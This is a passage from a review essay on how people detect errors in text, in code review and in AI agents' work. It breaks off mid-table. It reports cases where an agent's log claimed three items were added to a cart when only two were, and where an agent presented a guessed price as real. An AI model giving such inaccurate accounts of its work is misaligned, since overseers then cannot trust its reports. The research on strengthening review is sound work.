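Page 37 then has to remind her of this figure and not just of the survey. Finally, she has to compare the two numbers. *What Causes Children's Failures to Detect Inconsistencies in Text* distinguishes failing to have both statements in memory from failing to compare them. Here the comparison is difficult even if she remembers both, because the numbers differ only in the order of their last two digits. She could remember 412, read 421 and feel that she had seen it before.

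A written list removes most of these difficulties. When she reads page 3, she writes "participants: 412, p. 3", and when she reaches page 37, she looks up "participants" and sees the two numbers side by side. The list preserves the exact digits, and the label is a cue that doesn't weaken as she reads. A list also reduces the number of comparisons. The figures in a report with 200 of them form 19,900 possible pairs, too many to check. If they describe 50 quantities, with four mentions of each, only 300 pairs need to agree.

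A search tool works in much the same way, except that she doesn't have to decide on page 3 what to write down. When she reaches page 37, she can search for "participants" and see every sentence that contains the word, including the one with 412, whereas a search for "421" would find only the figure on page 37. She also needs to search for other terms, because page 3 may use "respondents" or "the sample" instead. And she has to search routinely for important figures, since nothing about 421 would make her suspect an error.

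Sometimes she can find the problem without going back. If page 37 says that 103 of the 421 participants, or 25.0%, gave up before the end, she can divide 103 by 421 and get 24.5%. The 25.0% would be correct for 412 participants. Recalculating lets her detect a contradiction between distant pages from a single sentence.

The reviewer can't determine from a list or a search which number is wrong, or whether either is. Perhaps 412 people completed the survey and 421 started it, and the report's only fault is leaving that out. Lists and searches are also much less useful when the conflict depends on an inference. If the survey is described as anonymous on page 3, and page 37 covers phone calls to the same people a year later, the two pages may share no figure and hardly any words. To catch the conflict, the reviewer has to understand that researchers can't phone participants without knowing who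 they are, and she has to remember page 3 when she reads about the calls. An agent's trace can contain the same kind of conflict, between a tool result and a conclusion many steps later.

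## How skilled editors detect and diagnose problems in writing

In 1987, the writing researchers John Hayes, Linda Flower, Karen Schriver, James Stratman and Linda Carey published a model of revision in which a person's goals largely determine which problems they detect. For example, someone who checks a survey report for conflicting numbers may not notice that its introduction is far too technical for its readers, though she probably would if she were reading with them in mind. The researchers based the model on studies in which writers thought aloud as they revised.

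### From reading to revising

In the model Guislain (1988) describes in *Revision*, a reviser first defines the task. She decides, usually without putting it into words, what revising involves, which qualities of the text matter and how she will do the work. This definition gives her goals and standards for reading the text. If a manager says "check this report", one editor may correct the spelling, while another may ask whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

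Someone reading to understand a text recognises words, works out the grammar, draws inferences, follows the gist and forms an idea of what the writer intended. A reader evaluating a text does all this too, but also compares the text with her standards and considers what its audience needs. The researchers linked each part of this reading to a kind of problem it can reveal. The table follows Guislain's version, with invented examples from a survey report.

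| What the reader does | Problem she can detect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises words | Spelling | "particpants" |
| Applies grammar | Grammar | "The results was clear" |
| Works out meanings | Ambiguity | An "it" that could mean the survey or the company |
| Draws inferences | Faulty logic, inconsistency | An anonymous survey with follow-up calls |
| Uses knowledge of the world | Errors of fact | A survey date before the company existed |
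| Applies conventions of the genre | Faulty structure | No description of the method |
| Infers the gist | Incoherence | A paragraph with no discernible point |
| Infers the writer's intentions | Disorganisation | The main finding buried in an appendix |
| Considers the audience | Unsuitable tone or difficulty | Unexplained statistics in a leaflet for customers |

On this account, the way a reader reads limits the kinds of problems she can detect. An editor who thinks her task is to correct sentences may never ask what a whole section is for, so she can't notice that it serves no purpose.

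People sometimes notice problems they aren't looking for. Anyone can notice a misspelling in a novel, and in the experiments described in the last section, readers slowed down at contradictions without being told to look for them. This is consistent with the model, since ordinary comprehension uses most of the same skills. Goals probably matter most for the problems near the bottom of the table. For example, a reader can understand every sentence of a report without wondering whether its order suits a busy manager.

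When a reviser detects a problem, her idea of it may be as vague as "this paragraph doesn't work" or as specific as "this pronoun could refer to two things". Hayes, Flower and their colleagues consider a problem diagnosed when the reviser can place it in a category she already knows.

Finally, she chooses a strategy. She can ignore the problem, put it off, look for more information, rewrite the passage, or use her diagnosis to fix the particular fault. The 1987 model confusingly called the last option "revision", the same name as the whole process, so Hayes (2004), in *What Triggers Revision?*, renamed it "repairing". She may also decide that the problem lies in the plan behind the text and change the plan instead.

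### What students and experienced writers try to fix

Interviews show how differently writers define revision. *Revision Strategies of Student Writers and Experienced Adult Writers* (Sommers, 1980) compared twenty first-year university students with twenty journalists, editors and academics. Each person wrote three essays and rewrote each of them twice. Sommers counted the words, phrases, sentences and ideas they deleted, substituted, added or reordered. She interviewed them about their changes, used the interviews to rank each writer's concerns, and had everyone suggest revisions to an essay by an anonymous author.

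Most of the students did not use the word "revision", which they considered a teacher's word. One instead said "scratch out and do over", which meant crossing out a word and putting in a better one. According to Guislain's summary, the students assumed that the meaning was already finished and only the wording needed work. The experienced writers used revision to find the shape of their argument, and made changes at every level. Sommers thought the students revised as they did because they had learned a narrow way of doing it, not because they were unwilling.

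Sommers did not have anyone rate the essays, so her study can't show whether the experienced writers' changes improved them. Making more changes is not necessarily a sign of skill. In a 1980 study by Bridwell, a hundred students in their last year of school wrote an essay and revised it at the next class meeting. Ratings of the most heavily revised essays ranged from the top of the scale to the bottom, and one of the least revised essays was rated highly. Faigley and Witte compared six inexperienced students, six advanced students and six expert adults, and found that the experts made fewer changes to their own texts than the advanced students did. When the experts revised the inexperienced students' essays, however, they made more changes that would alter a summary of the text. The number of corrections a reviewer makes therefore reveals little about how well she detects problems, unless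 we also know the kinds of problems she corrected.

The students in these studies may have been unable to see larger problems, or they may not have looked for them. In a 1979 survey of 248 first-year students by Wall and Petrosky, about 70% said their teachers had seldom or never required them to do more than correct errors. In *Redefining Revision for Freshmen* (1991), Wallace and Hayes tested the second possibility by asking two groups of first-year students to revise the same text. One group first received eight minutes of instruction on revising the text as a whole, and the other was only told to make it better. The instructed students made significantly more changes to the text as a whole, and judges rated their versions significantly higher.

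Eight minutes is too short to teach much new skill, so these students could probably already deal with large problems but hadn't considered it part of the job. This is good evidence that task definition matters. But the experiment measured the finished texts, not what the students noticed, so the instruction may have encouraged them to act on doubts they would otherwise have ignored. In signal detection terms, that would be a lower criterion rather than a higher d′.

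In a follow-up, *Better Revision in Eight Minutes?*, prompting students to revise globally also helped them improve their own drafts of college application letters. In a second experiment, the prompt did not help students with low test scores. Telling people what to look for seems to work only if they already have the skills to find and fix it.

### A letter with planted problems

To study detection more directly, Flower, Hayes and their colleagues (1986) planted problems in a coach's letter to a colleague about taking part in college sports. They asked students, teachers and professional writers to turn the letter into a handout for first-year students. Becker's *A Review of Writing Model Research Based on Cognitive Processes* reports that the experts detected only 58% of the planted problems, but 91% were gone from their finished versions, so at least 33% disappeared without being detected.

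Becker describes two explanations from Flower and colleagues. Under a rule of precedence, a writer who finds a problem with the whole text makes it her priority and stops looking for others. Under a rule of density, a writer who finds many problems in a passage replaces all of it because this is more efficient than fixing them one by one. In both cases, unnoticed faults disappear along with the old sentences.

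The precedence rule resembles satisfaction of search in radiology. Stopping early is sensible for a writer who is going to replace the passage anyway, but riskier for a reviewer who only sends comments. If she stops reading once she finds that a report answers the wrong question, she may miss incorrect figures that then reappear in the next draft.

The students had more trouble detecting the planted problems, and added many new ones as they rewrote. Becker gives no detection rate for the students, so her account doesn't show how large the experts' advantage was. According to Guislain's summary of the 1987 work, novices were less likely than experts to infer the gist or the writer's intentions, or to consider what readers need, and they treated revision largely as a sentence-level task. They would therefore tend to miss problems of organisation and audience, such as those a writer faces when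 turning a letter to a colleague into a handout for students.

The 58% may underestimate what the experts noticed. As Guislain points out, thinking aloud captures only part of what goes through a person's mind. An expert who replaces a clumsy sentence without comment may well have noticed that it was clumsy, but the researchers would have missed this if they counted detections from what people said.

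The figures also leave out false alarms, which are hard to measure in a revision task. A writer may change a good sentence only because she changed the one before it, and it would be odd to count that as a false alarm.

The task also encouraged rewriting, since the text had to be adapted for a new audience and purpose. A reviewer checking a finished report for mistakes has less reason to replace whole passages, so rewriting would accidentally remove fewer of the faults she overlooks.

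### Noticing a problem without being able to name it

Children can often tell that a sentence is unsatisfactory before they can explain why. In the early 1980s, Scardamalia and Bereiter studied this in ninety pupils in the fourth, sixth and eighth grades, roughly aged 9 to 14. After writing each sentence, a pupil chose one of eleven evaluations, explained the choice to a researcher, and then chose one of six ways to handle the problem. Most of the evaluations were appropriate, but only the eighth-graders, on average, also gave appropriate reasons for them. In Becker's account, 74% of the children thought the procedure made writing easier, although their revisions usually did not improve the text.

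The method may partly explain the gap between evaluation and diagnosis. The children could pick a suitable evaluation from a list but had to produce the explanation themselves, which is harder even for someone who understands the problem. The procedure also made them stop after every sentence, so the study doesn't show how often they would have noticed problems on their own.

In another study from 1983, Bereiter and Scardamalia had sixth- and twelfth-graders mark problems in essays, using green if they knew exactly what the problem was and red if they were unsure. The students then chose from thirteen cards with diagnoses such as "Incomplete idea". The colours recorded detection separately from diagnosis. A reviewer of an agent's report could do the same, so that she doesn't drop a suspicion just because she can't yet justify it. A colleague who knows the subject might be able to diagnose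 what she marked in red.

Skilled editors may diagnose familiar problems so quickly that diagnosis hardly counts as a separate step. Flower and colleagues compared expert writers with chess masters, and argued that novices are less able to see a problem "as a meaningful, familiar pattern". In the sentence "Walking to the station, the rain started," for example, the opening phrase has nothing suitable to attach to. An experienced editor has met hundreds of sentences like this, so she recognises the type and knows the usual repair, which is to say who was walking. A less experienced reader may only feel that the sentence is odd.

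In Roussel and Boivin's case studies of advanced secondary-school writers correcting errors in complex French sentences, the students with the highest rates of accurate corrections used fewer diagnosis strategies than those with average rates. They often questioned themselves, but generally made a precise correction as soon as they detected a problem. They may have recognised the type of error at once, or they may have known what the sentence should be without classifying the error. The study covers only grammar, where many errors have a standard repair. An editor who feels that an argument is weak will probably need to work out why before she can fix it.

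### Repair or rewrite

An editor who can't diagnose a problem can still rewrite the passage, but the rewrite can make an ambiguous sentence false. Suppose a report contains this sentence: "The company surveyed customers after they had complained, which was a mistake." If the editor sees that "which" could refer to the survey or to the complaints, she can ask the author which one was the mistake and change a few words. If she only finds the sentence awkward, she may write "The company made the mistake of surveying customers who had complained," which is clearer but may not be what the author meant.

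Repairing works best when the text is mostly sound and the editor knows what is wrong, because repairs leave the rest of the text alone. Becker notes that novices tend to rewrite instead because it looks simpler, but that rewriting can overload working memory, the limited store in which people hold and work on their current thoughts. The writer has to keep the purpose, the content and the new wording in mind at once. This may help explain why the students who revised the coach's letter introduced so many new problems.

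Rewriting a paragraph is worthwhile when it has many problems. If an editor needs three minutes to diagnose and repair each problem and twelve minutes to rewrite the paragraph, rewriting is faster once there are more than four problems. Rewriting can also remove wording problems she hasn't noticed, but it won't reliably remove a false statement. If the paragraph says a survey had 421 participants when it had 412, she will most likely copy the wrong number into her new version.

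According to the 1987 study, experts choose between these strategies to suit the purpose of the text, while novices apply a few rules to most problems. Ignoring a clumsy sentence can be a good decision if the expert plans to cut the section, but inexperienced writers often ignored problems because they had no better option.

A reviewer needs a diagnosis more when someone else will make the changes. In a 1982 study of teachers' comments, Sommers found that many were so vague they could have applied to any text, and that they mixed small points with large ones, so students could not tell what mattered most. A reviewer who writes only "This section is unclear" points out a problem but leaves the writer to diagnose it.

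### One's own writing and other people's

People miss many more problems in their own writing than in other people's. In a 1981 study by Bartlett, fifth-graders found about half of the problems their teachers had detected in other pupils' texts, but only 10% of those in their own.

The usual explanation is that writers can't easily read their own text as a newcomer would. The pupil knows who "he" is in her story, so she doesn't notice that the word could refer to any of three boys. Becker describes a similar idea in Bereiter and Scardamalia's work, that most writers read a mental version of what they planned to write instead of the words on the page. On this account, a familiar text is hard to check because the writer's memory supplies whatever is missing.

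But there is another possible reason for such a large gap. The problems left in a pupil's own text are the ones she didn't avoid or correct while writing, so they will include many she doesn't know are problems. If she believes "definately" is the correct spelling, she will both write it and fail to notice it. Her classmate makes different mistakes, which she may recognize as wrong. To separate the two explanations, researchers could plant the same types of error in a pupil's own text and in a classmate's. If she still missed more in her own, familiarity would be the likely cause.

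Bartlett's pupils were about ten or eleven years old, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about adults. The pattern is probably similar for them, though, since first-year university students are also relatively poor at detecting problems in their own texts. These students tend to concentrate on sentences and overlook a lack of focus or organisation.

### Knowing the language and knowing the subject

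An editor who is excellent at language can still miss an error that any specialist in the subject would catch. Suppose a report contains the sentence "With 412 participants, the margin of error is half a percentage point." The sentence is grammatical and clear. A statistician would know that the margin for a random sample of this size is nearly five points, and would suspect a misplaced decimal point. But she might miss a dangling phrase or an explanation that her readers can't follow.

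The two kinds of knowledge correspond to different rows of the table above, but they may also support each other. Becker reports that Alamargot and Chanquoy, in their review of writing models, argued that writers who know their topic need less working memory to select and organise ideas, and that fluent language frees working memory too. Similarly, an editor who doesn't have to puzzle over the technical terms may have more attention left for whether the argument holds together. Guislain suggests that novices find more errors of spelling and grammar than of organisation because recognising words and applying grammar may be largely automatic for them, while inferring a writer's purpose still takes effort.

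This argument is about writers, and subject experts aren't necessarily better editors overall. A specialist can fill in a missing step from her own knowledge without noticing that the text omits it. In a report for the public, a reader who doesn't know the subject may be better at detecting such gaps.

### Editing what an agent has written

An agent's prose usually contains few spelling or grammar errors, so an editor who defines her task as correcting sentences will find little to do and may conclude that the report is good. The problems she needs to detect are more likely to be ones such as a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence or a section that answers a slightly different question from the one the user asked. Wallace and Hayes's result suggests that telling her this before she starts would help, though the planted-problem study suggests that she would still miss some of them.

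Since she didn't write the report, she should be able to read it more like one of Bartlett's pupils reading a classmate's text. That advantage may shrink if she planned the report in detail and went through several drafts with the agent, because she then knows what each section is supposed to say and may read her plan into it. A colleague who has seen only the user's original request would be a better judge of whether the text makes sense by itself.

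Agents also make rewriting much easier. A reviewer who dislikes a paragraph can get a new one within seconds, without composing it or holding it in mind. This removes one of the main reasons for repairing a text instead of rewriting it, but the new paragraph can still contain the old factual error, or a new one, and she has to check sentences she didn't write. What she asks the agent for therefore matters. If the aquarium report described at the beginning gives an estimated youth price as if it were real, asking the agent to "make this paragraph clearer" may only produce a clearer paragraph with the same price. She can request the evidence she needs by asking, "Where does the youth price come from?"

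## What predicts defect detection in code review

In a code review, a programmer reads a colleague's proposed change before it becomes part of the project. Researchers can score reviewers on planted bugs more objectively than they can score editors on planted problems in prose. A program that charges a customer the wrong price is faulty no matter who reads it, whereas two editors may disagree about whether a paragraph is too technical.

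### Planted bugs and review comments

In real projects, nobody knows how many bugs the reviewers missed, so many studies count their comments instead. Most comments aren't about bugs. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) cites a finding by Siy and colleagues that 75% of the defects detected in reviews make code harder to change but don't make it fail. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result by Beller and colleagues, that only 15% of the changes prompted by reviews concerned how the program works.

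One likely reason is that programmers usually run tests before they ask for a review, and tests catch some of the faults that make a program fail. Tests don't catch a misleading variable name, so problems like that are left for the reviewer. A misleading name is also easier to see because it is there on the page, whereas to notice that a condition excludes the wrong customers, a reviewer has to work out what the program does with each kind of customer.

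A large number of comments is weak evidence that reviewers caught the bugs. Rahman and colleagues compared comments with later bug fixes in 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects. Files that soon needed a fix had 17% higher odds of having received a comment in the earlier review than other files did. Comments may still help, because reviewers probably comment more on complicated files, which also break more often.

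Their measure of missed bugs is crude too. They counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request to change it included a commit that touched the file and had a word such as "fix", "error" or "fail" in its message. By this rule, reviewers missed a bug in 57% of the files, which is hard to believe. Some of the fixes probably dealt with older problems, or with bugs that nobody could have seen in the earlier change. Experiments with planted bugs are smaller and more artificial, but they show which reviewers found which bugs.

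### Experience, familiarity and comprehension

General experience was a poor predictor in two fairly large experiments. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, had 106 people, 72 of them software developers, review a Java change of five short files without telling them it contained two bugs. One was a condition that tested whether a customer's membership level was greater than 2, so customers at level 2 did not get the discount the documentation promised. The other was a missing "break" statement, which doubled the shipping cost to the UK. About half the participants found each bug, and 30 found neither.

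Years of professional development, Java experience and code review experience did not significantly predict who found either bug. The researchers also asked how often people had programmed and reviewed code in the past three months. Of the ten tests (five measures for each of two bugs), only the one relating recent reviewing to finding the shipping bug was significant. If none of the measures had an effect, ten independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time.

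The second experiment gave a similar result. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) had 150 people review a 160-line Java change with two security flaws, and neither professional experience nor Java experience significantly predicted whether they found the flaws. But the estimates are imprecise. For the flaw that fewer people found, each step up the scale of professional experience could have had any effect from lowering the odds of finding it by about a third to raising them by about two fifths. The analysis also included several overlapping measures of experience, which makes the effect of any one harder to detect. These experiments neither support nor rule out a large effect of years of experience.

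Both teams also wrote new code for the experiment so that no reviewer would already know it. That makes the comparison fair, but it prevents experienced reviewers from using much of what they know about their own projects, such as which functions have caused trouble before. Using unfamiliar code may hide a real advantage of experience, just as chess players lose part of their skill outside their usual openings.

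In *Less is More*, only one of the 33 reviewers who received no special instructions noticed that the program could write a user's password to an error log. That reviewer worked at a bank whose staff received warning emails about sensitive information in logs, and so recognised the problem. This is a single case, but such specific knowledge fits the explanations based on stored patterns better than the number of years of experience does.

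Comprehension is harder to separate from experience, because experience is supposed to help reviewers understand changes. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) proposes a model of how reviewers understand a change, in which they compare the code with the solution they expected. Those expectations resemble the schemas described earlier. But the model is based on reviewers' strategies, and doesn't show how many more bugs reviewers find when they understand a change better.

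None of these experiments measured experience, familiarity and comprehension together, so it is still unclear whether experience matters once the other two are controlled. A better test would have programmers review changes to their own project and to an unfamiliar one, and would ask them comprehension questions about each change before they looked for bugs. If experienced reviewers found more bugs only because they understood the code better, their advantage would disappear once the analysis controlled for comprehension, even though experience may have improved their comprehension. Peitek and colleagues found that experience poorly predicts how quickly people understand short programs, which is a reason to measure experience and comprehension separately.

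### Memory, size and order

Delocalised defects are bugs that a reviewer can find only by connecting distant pieces of code. For example, one file may store a price in cents while another treats it as dollars, and each file looks fine by itself. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance*, measured the working memory of 50 people and had them review code. People with more working memory were better at finding delocalised defects, but working memory was only weakly associated with finding other defects. This makes sense if the reviewer has to remember that the price is in cents until she reaches the code that treats it as dollars. But the result is a correlation, and people with more working memory may differ in other ways.

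Baum and colleagues also found that people reviewed small changes significantly better than larger and more complex ones. Size and complexity usually increase together, so it is hard to separate their effects. In the open-source data, Rahman and colleagues found that each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by 8.7%. At that rate, a file in a ten-file pull request has about half the odds of receiving a comment that it would have in a two-file one.

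In the open-source data, files needed the fewest later fixes when they were in pull requests of about ten files, and more when the pull request was very small or very large. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context. Another possible explanation is that many small pull requests repair defect-prone files, which will need more fixes however good the review is.

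The order of the files also matters, because reviewers often follow the order on the screen. According to Bacchelli (2022), reviewers started with the file shown first in more than half of reviews. Review tools normally list files alphabetically, so a file's name can affect how much attention it gets. Fregnan and colleagues tested this by swapping the first and last of five files, each of which held one of the two bugs. When the discount bug came first, 34 of 56 people found it (61%), compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. The shipping bug was found by 26 of 50 (52%) when it came first and 24 of 56 (43%) when it came last, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

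The experiment is too small to show that order affects some bugs and not others. Both differences point in the same direction, and by a rough calculation the gap between them could also be due to chance. A loss of attention would explain both differences. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. About three quarters of them thought the position of the bugs had not affected them, but they could not tell from a single review how they would have done with the files in another order.

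In real projects, file position has little if any effect on later bug fixes. Rahman and colleagues report that 56.7% of files in first position later needed a fix, compared with 61.5% in thirtieth position. The correlation between position and later fixes was 0.02. Alphabetical order tends to put certain kinds of file, particularly tests, near the end, so even this small difference may not come from reviewers' attention. A reviewer could still use the experimental result by reading the riskiest file first. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports that when people read the test code before the rest, they found more of the defects in the tests and the same share of those in the main code.

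Reading the whole file before examining any line closely may also help. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes an eye-tracking experiment by Uwano and colleagues in which participants who spent too little time on this first pass, called a scan, took longer to find the defects. When Sharif, Falcone and Maletic repeated the experiment in 2012, people who scanned for longer found the defect sooner.

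Unlike a radiologist taking a first glance at an image, a programmer scanning code has to read. The scan probably helps her learn what the program is for and where its parts are, so she has some expectations when she returns to the details. But the participants chose how long to scan, so better programmers may have scanned for longer. To show that the scan itself helps, researchers would have to randomly assign people to scan first or go straight to the details.

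### Checklists and instructions

Companies can change how a reviewer reads more easily than they can increase her working memory. In a 1987 experiment by Basili and Selby, 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students looked for faults in small programs by reading the code or by running tests. The readers used stepwise abstraction, which meant working out what each small piece of code did, combining these descriptions into a description of the whole program, and comparing that with what the program was supposed to do. The professionals found more faults by reading than by testing, while the students' results were mixed. This is good evidence that careful reading can find faults, but it doesn't show that stepwise abstraction is better than other ways of reading.

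Checklists have a mixed record. Braz and colleagues cite studies by Porter and colleagues and by Lanubile and Visaggio, in which people reviewing descriptions of what a program should do, not code, found no more defects with a checklist than people who read however they liked. They also cite a study by Oladele and Adedayo, in which students with a checklist found more issues and raised half as many false alarms, so their d′ was higher.

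*Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* (Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary reviewing with a checklist and with a checklist that also guided people through the code. It found no strong overall relationship between guidance and performance, although Horizons, a Swiss research magazine, reports that checklists can make the search for errors more efficient. Horizons puts the number of participants at 70. Most were new to code review, so the study's result may not apply to experienced reviewers.

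The largest effect in any of these experiments came from a much simpler instruction. Braz and colleagues told one group just to review the code, and told a second group that the researchers were interested in security problems. Two more groups received the security instruction and a checklist, either a general one with 22 items or one with seven items that all applied to this change. Besides writing the password to the error log, the code used MD5, an outdated method, to scramble stored passwords. The percentages below are calculated from the counts in the paper.

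| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Same, with a 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Braz and colleagues say the security instruction made reviewers eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure refers to odds. With the instruction alone, the share of reviewers who found a flaw, averaged across the two flaws, rose from 12% to 54%, a little more than four times as many. That is still a very large effect for one sentence of instructions. Adding a checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when every item was relevant.

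Many of the reviewers without the instruction said they had focused on other things, such as readability. They resemble the students who revised only sentences because they thought that was what revision meant. But among reviewers told to look for security problems, the most common reason for missing the outdated method was a lack of knowledge or experience. A checklist can remind a reviewer to check how a program protects passwords, but that won't help much if she doesn't know that MD5 is weak. An instruction therefore seems to work by getting people to use knowledge they already have.

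These results don't include false alarms, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from a higher d′ and how much from a lower criterion. The researchers read the reviewers' comments to decide whether each reviewer had identified the flaws, so a vague complaint about security probably didn't count. The experiment also didn't test whether people looking for security problems miss more bugs of other kinds, as radiologists looking for cancer missed the gorilla.

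Some evidence goes against this worry. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) tested whether a comment that points out one bug makes later reviewers look for similar bugs and overlook others. According to Fregnan and colleagues' summary, the comment did not have this effect, but reminded reviewers of bugs they don't usually look for. However, a comment about one bug is a much weaker hint than an instruction about the purpose of the whole review.

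### Code labelled as AI-generated

Many companies tell programmers to be especially careful with code written by an AI. Khojah and colleagues tested what reviewers do when they believe they are looking at such code. They recruited 32 practitioners from 20 organisations, with an average of seven years in the industry, and showed each one four Python files of about 77 lines. Some passages carried a label with the name of an invented AI tool and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. People had written all of the code. Each passage had the label for some participants but not for others, so the label was the only difference.

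People spent longer looking at labelled passages. They spent about 5 seconds more than the usual 15 on one six-line passage, and about 15 seconds more, an increase of 60%, on a more complex 25-line passage. The label made little difference for short, simple passages. It also had no reliable effect on the length of the jumps people's eyes made, which the researchers measured because shorter jumps suggest closer reading. Several participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements didn't confirm this.

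The study can't show whether the extra time helped them find bugs, because Khojah and colleagues did not score detection. They planted faults to make the task realistic and told participants that their performance would not be assessed. Jump length is also just one sign of thoroughness, because someone who reads a passage twice may make jumps of the same length both times and still catch something on the second reading.

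Some of the extra time may have come from the prompt rather than suspicion. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, and some treated it as a requirement, going back and forth between it and the code to see whether they matched. This could be useful, since a reviewer needs to know what the author was asked to do to notice that the code does something else. To separate the two effects, researchers could give some participants the label without the prompt, and others the prompt without any mention of AI.

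Other labels can also change where people look. In an earlier experiment by Bertram, Hong and colleagues, cited by Khojah and colleagues, reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to its tests when they thought a machine had written the change. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) report that 37 students distributed their attention differently when a change supposedly came from a senior programmer rather than a junior one, but performed about equally well. Parts of the paper's method section seem to describe another experiment, so the result needs confirmation, but it is still a reason not to treat a change in eye movements as evidence that people detect more or fewer bugs.

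### More code for each reviewer

In the experiments, every participant had time to read the code. Reviewers at work may have less time, because AI tools let their colleagues produce more code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company, from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company had labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

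The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

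These percentages are easy to misread because the volume grew: for every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. At the rates above, people commented on about 39 of the first 100 and about 65 of the 310, so they commented on more pull requests than before. But the number nobody reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

Surveys and open-source data suggest that other reviewers are under similar pressure, though it is less clear how much human review has declined. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents reported that more pull requests needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most of the open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations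 that work on AI. The review rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower than for others, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, so a few people who submit many pull requests may account for much of it.

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers had used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review. This may help them understand the code, but a reviewer who starts from an AI's explanation may form fewer expectations of her own.

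At the company He and colleagues studied, the usual signs of quality hardly changed. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. He and colleagues consider this evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, because developers would probably have had to undo more changes if reviewers had started letting through many serious bugs.

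But none of these figures measures how well reviewers detect bugs. The merge rate depends on the reviewers' decisions, so it can stay high because the code is good or because they approve almost everything. Developers undo a change only if someone notices the problem and doesn't fix it another way. A security flaw like the password in the log might go unnoticed for years.

The number of bugs that get through review also depends on how many there were to begin with. Suppose 100 pull requests used to contain 10 bugs and reviewers caught 6. If 100 AI-written pull requests contain only 6 bugs and reviewers catch 2, the same number still get through (four), although the reviewers' hit rate has fallen from 60% to 33%. A company could end up undoing the same number of changes in both cases, so it would have to plant bugs to detect the drop in the hit rate.

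## What people catch and miss when they review agents' work

The aquarium task comes from the first of three studies in which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues checked an agent's results themselves and compared them with what participants believed. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm with some experience with agents. None of the studies compared participants by expertise.

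### Working alongside a web agent

In the first study, participants had the agent run three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Adding a pizza to a restaurant's online cart went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, saving all the tuna appetizers from a recipe site in five of ten, and calculating the savings at the aquarium in ten of twelve.

These figures don't show how many errors people failed to notice, because some participants noticed a problem and let it go. One saw that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and decided this was "probably good enough". Another noticed that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

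The participant did miss the pizza error. They had added garlic puffs and fries to the order, and the agent's log listed three items as added to the cart. The participant read the log and believed it, although the cart in the browser held only two.

Many participants looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the trace only when something in the answer seemed unlikely. This saves time, but it catches only errors that make the answer look odd. If the agent guessed the youth price, the savings might be off by a few dollars, and nobody would find the total strange.

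### Accepting a reasonable process

In the second study, the researchers showed twelve people finished runs and asked whether each result was correct. Eight of them had also been in the first study. The participants saw the trace summarised in one of three ways: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text linked to screenshots, or a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions.

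Participants judged 39% of the wrong results correctly with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. They did much better on the right results, at 92%, 83% and 100%. But each summary came with its own tasks, only two of which had wrong results, so the checklist may have had easier errors. "Insufficient information" also counted as a correct answer for some tasks, which makes these figures hard to compare with ordinary catch rates.

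Participants who accepted a wrong result often said they did so because the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that its steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Others said they could see supporting evidence for everything they would have checked.

A sensible process is weak evidence that an agent's answer is right, because wrong runs often follow the same process. To calculate the savings at the aquarium, an agent should look up the prices, multiply the daily prices by four visits and subtract the cost of the passes. It can guess a price and still do the other steps correctly. A reviewer who relies on the plan will accept both right and wrong runs, and her d′ will be low.

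Reading the agent's process helped people notice when it had skipped a step. In one task, the agent had to find reviews by people with children, and a participant noticed that it never checked whether a reviewer had a child. So a summary of the steps may help people find a missing step, but help much less with finding one that the agent carried out badly.

### A faster display with the same misses

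In the third study, twelve new participants each judged eight finished results, half of them wrong. They used the agent's original display for four and a redesigned one for the other four. The new display combined the checklist and the assumptions with the full trace, so clicking a requirement led to the relevant step and screenshot. Participants could use the web freely, and the researchers asked them to spend about five minutes on each result.

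Overall accuracy was 73% with the original display and 77% with the new one. The paper doesn't list the catches and false alarms, but one can work them out from its averages:

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
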